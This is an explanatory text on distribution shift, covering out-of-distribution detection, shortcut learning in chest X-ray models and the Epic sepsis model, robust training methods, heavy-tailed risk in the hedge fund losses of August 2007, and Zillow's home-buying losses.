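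In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved that without restrictions on what the foreign images may be, no algorithm can learn to detect them reliably, however many familiar images it receives. Much of the difficulty arises because the training data contain no foreign images, so an algorithm can't learn from them what will turn up later. Overlap between familiar and foreign images also causes errors. If a blurred shape could equally be a dog or a wolf, and wolves are foreign, either decision will sometimes be wrong. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, but a detector that works must rely partly on assumptions about what the foreign images are like.

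Later comparisons have confirmed this. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) varied the network, the training method, the dataset and how much the unfamiliar images differed from the familiar ones. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top categories did best when the unfamiliar images were close to the known classes. Scores based on the geometry of the network's internal features closed the gap as the images became less similar to those classes. On transformers, a newer design, the best methods were mostly ones that rebuild those features from a few main directions and measure what is left over. They also cite Krumpl and colleagues, who ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training recipe and found that no detector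 was best for all of them.

Some older results are suspect because test images meant to show only objects from unfamiliar classes sometimes contained objects from the known ones. NINCO, a newer test set, uses images checked by hand to exclude known objects.

No detector is best in every case, so users must choose one for a given network before any foreign images have arrived. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose detectors by measuring neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to squeeze the internal features of each class into a tight cluster. They learned how these measurements relate to the best choice of detector on one type of convolutional network, then applied the relation to another. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, this cut the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55 to 80%. Tight clusters may also have a drawback. Harun and colleagues,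 whose work Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier discuss, controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse improved the detection of foreign images but hurt generalisation to shifted images of known classes, such as a cartoon cat.

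## Medical models used at other hospitals

A model that reads chest X-rays usually learns from images taken at one or two hospitals, but most of its users work elsewhere. Medical researchers call a test on new patients from the training hospitals internal validation, and a test on patients from other hospitals external validation. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had compared the two for deep networks reading X-rays.

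### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Researchers gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The scores below are AUROCs, which here mean the probability that a network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

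| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

As expected, the networks trained at a single hospital did worse at the other one. The score of 0.931 on the two hospitals combined is more surprising, because the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on them separately.

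The explanation is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. On the pooled images, a rule that ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image does rather well. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of pneumonia-free images that come from NIH. With ties counting as half,

AUROC = ab + ½ · [ a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b ] = ½ · (a + b).

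The test sets had a ≈ 0.92 and b ≈ 0.80, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A network can exploit the rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart, so the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital from the image. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, perhaps because the hospitals process and compress their images differently.

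To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they raised Mount Sinai's rate to 9.9% and cut NIH's to 0.1%, the score on new images from the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

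The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. In the main experiment, the network trained on both archives had the highest Indiana score of the three, so pooling the data did no visible harm there. But a buyer could mistake the 0.931 score for a measure of how well the network detects pneumonia.

A hospital that trains a model on its own patients can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network made no errors in distinguishing portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department).

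### Why training picks the hospital marker

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose half the patients in a training set have pneumonia, and a network can use either of two features of each X-ray. A cloudy patch in the lung gives the right answer for 80% of the images, and a hospital marker gives it for 90%. Empirical risk minimisation trains the network to minimise its average error, so the network learns to use the marker. It is also right on 90% of held-out images from the same hospitals, which seems to confirm that the marker is reliable. At a new hospital where the marker is unrelated to disease, the network is right only 50% of the time, although the cloudy patch would still have given the right answer 80% of the time.

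Letting the network use both features doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to add their log-odds. The marker has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and the patch has a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4. The marker outweighs the patch whenever they disagree, so the network gives the same diagnoses as it would with the marker alone.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

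In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in X-rays. Their training data often combined COVID-19 cases from one source with patients from another who were healthy or had other illnesses. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly, which is a more serious problem than the 90% marker in the example above.

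DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images of patients without the disease. Their networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Training on the Valencia images and testing on the first dataset produced a similar drop, even though the Valencia cases and controls came from the same region.

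They considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks might rely less on shortcuts, but using them did not shrink the gap. The labels might also have meant different things, since the published images probably showed obvious disease while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. So they relabelled the Valencia images, counting a case only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

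The most direct evidence came from editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted odds.

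These networks probably also learned something about lungs. When the researchers trained a second kind of network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 cases, it changed markers and borders but also made the lungs cloudier. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their measurements, which did not establish how much of the performance that remained in Valencia came from other shortcuts.

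Some shortcuts could also work at other hospitals. For example, a patient's sex is easy to read from an X-ray at any hospital, so a network can use it to help predict infection wherever men and women have different infection rates. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which a network can learn to detect the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapsed lung itself. It would pass external validation at every hospital that uses chest tubes and then miss the untreated patients in the emergency department.

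Better data collection removes some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. Their results showed that image sharpness and contrast could be used to predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method misses any kind of shortcut for which no one has built a detector.

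### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The company Epic makes medical records software that covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to its chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the record. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

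*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, but the model's AUROC in Michigan was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model produced alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%.

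Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that if the software alerted staff only the first time a patient's score passed 6, they would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one who would develop sepsis. If they re-evaluated patients every time their score was above 6, they would have to evaluate 109 to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

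Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that hospitals tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. It would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

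Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported that it caught only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians missed. These seem to be the same patients, because 183 is 7% of 2,552. The AUROC doesn't show whether finding 183 extra patients justifies alerts in nearly one hospitalisation in five. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

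Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, whereas the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not clinically meaningful (IHPI, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). So the drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 reflects both a new hospital and a new definition of sepsis, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

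A later Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model found what looks like the chest-tube problem. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. When they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the figure was 62%. For predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it was 53%, close to guessing. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. For example, the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, a shortcut that works at any hospital but only once a doctor has begun to act.

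### The second version, and what counts as a good score

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The second version also did much better than the first before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

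This is a real improvement, but the model still needed different alert thresholds at different hospitals. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss many more cases than it intended. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis. The evaluation also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

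| Evaluation of the second version | Retrained locally | AUROC per hospital stay | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

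Dutta and colleagues kept the model and the patients the same and changed only the definition of sepsis. Across 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. The mix of patients had a larger effect. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. As with the pooled X-rays, the overall AUROC was higher because it included many comparisons between patients who were easy to tell apart.

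Tuttle and colleagues, at Tufts Medicine near Boston, found that the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.86 when scored once per hospital stay, the usual method, but 0.62 when scored on every prediction, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The per-stay score uses each patient's highest risk estimate, but for sepsis patients it considers only the eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it, so there was little time for a false alarm. Local retraining may explain part of the difference from the other two evaluations, but Tuttle and colleagues also averaged their scores differently.

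By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Equal test scores, different models

Suppose the cloudy patch in the earlier example had also been right 90% of the time in training. The two features would then predict equally well in the training data, and which one a model learned might depend on the random numbers used to start training. A model that learned either feature would score 90% on the held-out test, but at the new hospital one model would score 90% and the other 50%.

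D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained sets of networks that differed only in their random seed, then ran stress tests, which evaluate networks on data chosen to differ from the training data in a specific way. One set graded diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. These networks performed almost identically on photographs from familiar camera types, but their results varied much more on a camera type absent from the training data.

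### Training methods that target shortcuts

One remedy is to stop minimising the average error. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training examples into groups and minimises the error of whichever group does worst:

minimise over h: max over groups g of R_g(h),

where R_g is the average loss in group g. In the X-ray example, let one group contain the 90% of images where the marker matches the diagnosis, and the other the 10% where it doesn't. A model that relies on the marker has errors of 0% and 100%. One that relies on the lung has an error of 20% in each group, if the two features err independently. Group DRO therefore picks the lung.

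Sagawa and colleagues tested the method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), partly on the celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare. It did little at first, because a large network can fit every training example, and once the training error is zero in all groups there is no worst group left to improve. When the researchers added strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, or stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. However, the method requires someone to label the groups, and a hospital that already knows which images contain a misleading marker could often crop it out instead.

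Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs no extra information except which hospital each image came from. It looks for features for which the same classifier works best at every training hospital. If the marker is right 95% of the time at one training hospital and 85% at another, its best weight differs between them, so the method should discard it. It should keep the lung patch, which is right 80% of the time at both. Their test used handwritten digits whose colours predicted the label in training but mostly contradicted it in the test images. On those images, ordinary training reached 17% accuracy and invariant risk minimisation 67%, while a perfect invariant classifier could reach 75%.

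If the marker were right 90% of the time at both hospitals, nothing in the data would show that it was misleading. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) that this weakness is general. In a linear model, invariant risk minimization can need more training environments than there are misleading features. In nonlinear models, it can fail badly unless the new data resemble the training data, in which case ordinary training might have worked too.

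Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then tested whether any of these methods beat ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, under equal conditions. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They gave every method the same network and tuned each with the same effort. On average, no method beat carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation by more than about one percentage point. Many earlier gains had apparently come from tuning the new method more carefully than the old one it was compared with.

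WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2020, tests models on shifts that occur in practice rather than artificial ones. One of its tasks is to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that did not supply training data. Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy at familiar and new hospitals on this task. Ordinary training reached about 93% accuracy at familiar hospitals and 70% at the new one. Group DRO scored 68% at the new hospital and invariant risk minimisation 64%, but repeated runs of each method varied by several points, so these scores are weak evidence of which method is better.

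### Measuring the drop and finding its cause

Developers with data from several hospitals can run a kind of external validation before they sell a model. In leave-one-hospital-out testing with five hospitals, they train five models, each on data from a different set of four, and test each model on the hospital left out. The separate results are more useful than their average, because a buyer's hospital may resemble the one with the worst result.

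Five hospitals are a small sample, however many images they supply. If someone tested a finished model at five randomly chosen hospitals, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of √(3.689 / 10) ≈ 0.61, or 61 percentage points, for its average accuracy across all hospitals. A model's performance can also change over time at the same institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) found that a COVID-19 model with an AUROC of 0.76 scored 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ended 11 months later.

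When performance drops, the remedy depends on what changed. Say a model errs on 10% of outpatients and 30% of inpatients at its home hospital, where 80% of patients are outpatients. Its error there is 14%. At a new hospital it errs on 15% of outpatients and 35% of inpatients, only 40% of patients are outpatients, and the error is 27%. Giving the home results the new hospital's mix yields

0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 30% = 22%.

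So 8 of the 13 lost points come from the changed inputs. The other 5 come from a changed relation between inputs and answers, assuming patients within each type are otherwise alike. More inpatients in the training data might recover some of the 8 points, but recovering the other 5 requires labelled cases from the new hospital.

This simple split fails when the new hospital has patients unlike any at the old one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* therefore compares the two hospitals on the kinds of patient that both have. The method divides the drop into three parts: a larger share of familiar but difficult cases, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training.

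### Monitoring after adoption

A validated model can still become unreliable, as Epic's sepsis model did when COVID-19 arrived. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

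Staff can track the number of alerts daily because counting them doesn't require diagnoses. Accuracy is harder to monitor because the alerts change what doctors do. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the formal definition of sepsis, so the patient becomes more likely to meet it, and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the second version arrived, and found no significant change. They note that the problem has no standard solution.

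Many US hospitals use predictive models without checking how accurate they are on local data. In a national survey that Nong and colleagues published in 2025, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own data.

Regulators have put most of the duties on developers. Guidance the US Food and Drug Administration completed in December 2024 lets the maker of a medical device submit a plan for later changes, such as retraining, along with the tests each change must pass. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required vendors of certified health records software to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including any external validation. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping that requirement.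 Neither the guidance nor the rule requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it.

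## Financial models when markets turned

When many funds use similar trading models, the models can affect prices, much as a sepsis alert can change what doctors do and therefore the data used in later evaluations of the model. In August 2007, hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered losses that were practically impossible according to their risk models. In November 2021, the property website Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business, which used an algorithm to help price houses, after overpaying for thousands of them.

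The risk models of 2007 were flawed mainly because analysts had estimated the size and frequency of future losses from past returns. The models were statistical formulas, far simpler than modern AI, but a neural network trained on the same returns would have had no more information about losses that those returns did not contain.

### A loss of 25 standard deviations

By mid-August 2007, a flagship hedge fund at the investment bank Goldman Sachs had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The standard deviation measures the typical size of a day's gain or loss. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such a loss would be if daily returns followed a normal distribution, or bell curve.

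The table below gives their figures, assuming 250 trading days a year, next to the same calculation for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This curve is also bell-shaped and has the same standard deviation, but it has heavy tails.

| Loss of at least | Normal distribution | Student t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | once in 44 days | once in 49 days |
| 3 | once in 741 days | once in 144 days |
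| 5 | once in 13,932 years | once in 2.5 years |
| 7 | once in 3.1 billion years | once in 6.6 years |
| 10 | once in 5 × 10²⁰ years | once in 19 years |
| 25 | once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | once in 295 years |

For a loss of k standard deviations, the probability under this Student t distribution is

(1/π) · [ arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²) ] ≈ 0.21 / k³.

At k = 10 that is about 2 in 10,000. Under the normal distribution it is about 8 in 10²⁴.

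One such loss is therefore overwhelming evidence against the normal model. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. By Taleb's account, the fund's partners called the loss a ten-standard-deviation event. Suppose someone is at first 99.9999% sure that returns are normal and gives the Student t distribution the remaining one chance in a million. A loss of that size is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as likely under the Student t, so by Bayes' rule the odds become more than 27 trillion to one against the normal distribution.

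Dowd and colleagues also concluded that the banks were more likely to have had wrong models than such bad luck. But they dismissed heavy tails as an excuse, arguing that raising such a tiny probability by a hundred orders of magnitude makes no practical difference. The last row of the table, once in 295 years, suggests that it can, because with many funds in many markets, somebody will probably have such a day within a career.

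If the days in August 2007 had been independent, two consecutive losses of 25 standard deviations would have been expected about once in 22 million years, even under the Student t distribution, so something must have connected them. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, concluded that either returns had extraordinarily heavy tails or the standard deviation itself changed over time and occasionally spiked. If the standard deviation had risen tenfold that week, a loss of 25 old standard deviations would have been only 2.5 new ones.

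### Tail exponents

Many heavy tails follow a power law. For large x,

Pr(loss > x) ≈ C · x^(−α),

where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. The Student t distribution in the table has α = 3, so doubling the size of a loss makes it 2³ = 8 times rarer. Under the normal distribution, going from 10 to 20 standard deviations makes a loss more than 10⁶⁵ times rarer.

The exponent α determines whether the distribution has a finite mean and variance. Losses between x and 2x have a probability proportional to x^(−α) and a size of roughly x, so their contribution to the mean is proportional to x^(1−α). Each doubling of x multiplies that contribution by 2^(1−α). The contributions shrink and have a finite sum only if α is above 1. Otherwise, the mean is infinite or undefined. The variance depends on squared losses, so the multiplier becomes 2^(2−α), and the variance is finite only if α is above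 2.

In *Fat tails are weird*, Piekniewski simulated how fat tails affect averages. The average of normal draws settled quickly. The average settled much more slowly for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. In theory, halving the typical error for that distribution takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite. For the Cauchy distribution, with α = 1, the average never settled, because sooner or later one draw is large enough to move the average of all the earlier ones.

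Estimates of the tail exponent α for daily share returns are often near 3. At that value, the mean and variance are finite, but squared returns have an exponent of half that, 1.5, so the estimated variance converges as slowly as the average in the Pareto simulation. The standard deviation Viniar used to measure the losses was therefore uncertain too.

A model can predict ordinary days well and still badly underestimate extreme losses. In 1,000 days, the normal model predicts about 23 losses beyond two standard deviations and the Student t about 20, a difference easily obscured by random variation. Banks often summarise risk by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. This loss is 2.3 standard deviations under the normal distribution and 2.6 under the Student t. A bank that used the normal distribution when the Student t was correct could get nearly the right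 value at risk and still underestimate the chance of a ten-standard-deviation loss by a factor of 10¹⁹.

### Estimators that discount outliers

Training can also go wrong when the data have heavy tails. Piekniewski gave an algorithm the toy problem of finding the best dividing point between two groups of numbers, one centred on −1 and the other on 1. By symmetry, the answer is 0. The algorithm started with a guess and moved it towards each new number, in smaller and smaller steps. With normally distributed data, it ended near 0. With heavy-tailed Cauchy data, it settled at a different, arbitrary point each time, because a few huge numbers had moved the guess far from 0 and the later steps were too small to bring it back.

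Piekniewski speculates that the same could happen to a weight deep inside a neural network. The problem with the guess is easy to fix. If each number moves the guess by a fixed amount, however far away it is, the algorithm finds the median, which is 0. Estimators that limit the influence of outliers are called robust. They work well when the outliers are recording errors, or when the aim is to find the centre of the data.

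Investors, however, need to know about the outliers. Khandani and Lo describe a gamble that pays $100,000 with probability 98% and loses $1 million with probability 2%. Its average payoff is $78,000. Raise the loss to $10 million and the average becomes

0.98 × $100,000 − 0.02 × $10,000,000 = −$102,000.

The median is $100,000 in both versions, and so is the average after trimming the highest and lowest 5% of outcomes. A ruinous gamble therefore looks as good as a profitable one by either measure. Some robust methods estimate the true mean of heavy-tailed data more reliably than a plain average does. But there is a 36% chance that the loss never occurs in 50 rounds of this gamble, and then no method can estimate its size from the results.

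### Extreme value theory and its limits

Extreme value theory takes the opposite approach and fits a curve to the largest losses alone. An analyst picks a high threshold u and looks only at the amounts by which losses exceed it. A theorem from the 1970s shows that for most common distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution once the threshold is high enough:

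Pr(loss > u + y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with exponent α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes an exponential, and a negative ξ means losses have a maximum. The analyst doesn't have to assume that ordinary days follow a normal distribution or any other particular curve.

The difficulty is that extremes are few. Take ten years of data, or 2,500 days, and a threshold of 2% that losses exceeded on 50 of them. Suppose the best estimates are β = 1% and ξ = 1/3, which corresponds to α = 3. A daily loss of 20% then has a probability of

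0.02 × (1 + 18/3)^(−3) = 0.02 / 343 ≈ 0.00006,

or about once in 69 years. But the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√50 ≈ 0.19, so a 95% range runs from about 0 to 0.7. With the same β, a loss of 20% would occur once in 13 million years at ξ = 0 and once in eight years at ξ = 0.7. Lowering the threshold provides more data, but the extra days are more ordinary, and the formula may not hold for them.

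The calculation also treats the 50 days as independent, although bad days tend to cluster. *Critical Market Crashes* examines the 14 largest falls of the Dow Jones share index in the twentieth century, counting each unbroken run of losing days as one fall. Three lasted one or two days, and nine lasted four or more. In the largest, in October 1987, the index lost 30.7% over four days. If the 50 extreme days belong to 12 episodes, the estimate's reliability is closer to that of one based on 12 independent observations than one based on 50.

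Piekniewski showed that a slight dependence between variables can produce apparently impossible events. He averaged 80,000 random pixel values between 0 and 1, then did so again after adding the same small random number, at most 0.012 in either direction, to every pixel. The average of independent pixels has a standard deviation of about 0.289/√80,000 ≈ 0.001, so a shared shift of 0.012 moves it by almost 12 standard deviations, even though no single pixel looks unusual. A portfolio of several hundred shares is vulnerable in the same way to anything that pushes all its positions in one direction.

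### Crowded trades in August 2007

The funds hit hardest in August 2007 held some shares and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so that market-wide moves would cancel out. Because the funds' methods were secret, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type on US shares. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better, on the assumption that both would return towards the average.

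From 7 to 9 August the simulated strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%, a total of 6.85%. Its daily standard deviation in 2006 had been 0.52%, which would be 0.52 × √3 ≈ 0.90% over three independent days. The loss was 7.6 times that. On 10 August the strategy gained 5.92%, or 11.4 daily standard deviations. Over the whole week it lost only 0.43%.

The rebound suggests that the shares had not lost their underlying value. Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Other funds had used similar methods to choose similar shares, so the sale pushed prices against them too. Many then cut their own positions, which deepened the losses and made them miss part of the recovery. Khandani and Lo stressed that their evidence was indirect, because they had no access to the funds' records. In a follow-up, Khandani and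 Lo (2011) used transactions data to date a short burst of selling to 1 August and a longer one to the morning of 6 August. They also found signs that, starting on 8 August, firms that normally stood ready to trade temporarily withdrew money.

The strategy had become more dangerous as it became more popular. Its simulated average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as competitors arrived, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. Buying falling shares and selling rising ones also reduces price swings, so the funds' own trades helped lower the volatility in their data, and that low volatility seemed to justify more borrowing.

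In August 1998, during the crisis that brought down Long-Term Capital Management, the simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. A fund could have included that crisis in its data, fitted a heavy-tailed distribution correctly, and still missed the risk of August 2007, because far less money followed such strategies in 1998. August 2007 was therefore partly a distribution shift, and more years of old data would not have captured it, even if they included other rare events.

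### Zillow Offers

Zillow's losses happened without an extreme event. The company launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy houses for cash, renovate them and resell them. It already had the Zestimate, a model that estimated the current value of over 100 million US homes. In February 2021, Zillow announced that its initial offers in some markets would come from the Zestimate, according to *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), a Western District of Washington order in an investor lawsuit.

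*Zillow's home buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* reports that the Zestimate had a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for others. For homes on the market, this means half the estimates were off by 1.9% or less, but the other half can be off by any larger amount. The median error also measures accuracy on the wrong task, because Zillow needed to know what a house would sell for after renovation, which ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* describes as forecasting more than six months ahead.

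Owners' decisions also made actual purchases differ from the usual test. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and the model is equally likely to value it at $285,000 or $315,000. The model's average error is zero, but if owners know what their houses are worth and accept only the higher offer, the buyer overpays by 5% on every purchase.

Buying many houses averages out independent pricing errors, but not an error that affects every prediction in the same way. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021. If its model's errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 7%, the average error across those houses would be about 0.07%. But a forecast of market growth that is five percentage points too high raises the predicted price of every house, and buying more houses does not reduce that error.

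Fortune (2021), citing Bank of America, reports that sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, apparently Zillow's main range, were 48% higher in May 2021 than a year before, but that growth had slowed to about 3% by early November. House prices were still rising nationally, but a buyer who had counted on the spring's pace could lose money even if prices didn't fall. The same house now had a different future price, so this was a concept shift.

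On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would wind down its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to buy. On that day's earnings call, executives said that Zillow would lose 5 to 7% per home in the fourth quarter, after gaining 5.76% in the second. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that Zillow could not predict prices "to a level of accuracy that makes this a safe business to be in", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021).

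### The algorithm or the managers

Investors who sued Zillow put much of the blame on its decision to override its pricing algorithms. Court documents cited in Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* allege that the algorithms at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow offered too little and missed its purchasing targets in June 2021. The complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz, claims that Zillow then set out to buy more houses through a programme called Project Ketchup. Managers allegedly added up to 7% to the algorithm's price, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. A district court summarised these claims in an order that Zillow Group (2026) reprinted in its appeal to the Supreme Court.

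The investors also allege that Zillow cut the rates it paid contractors, many of whom then turned down its work. Unrenovated houses piled up. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow sold only 3,032 houses in the quarter in which it bought 9,680. Each delay raised Zillow's costs and meant it had to predict prices further ahead.

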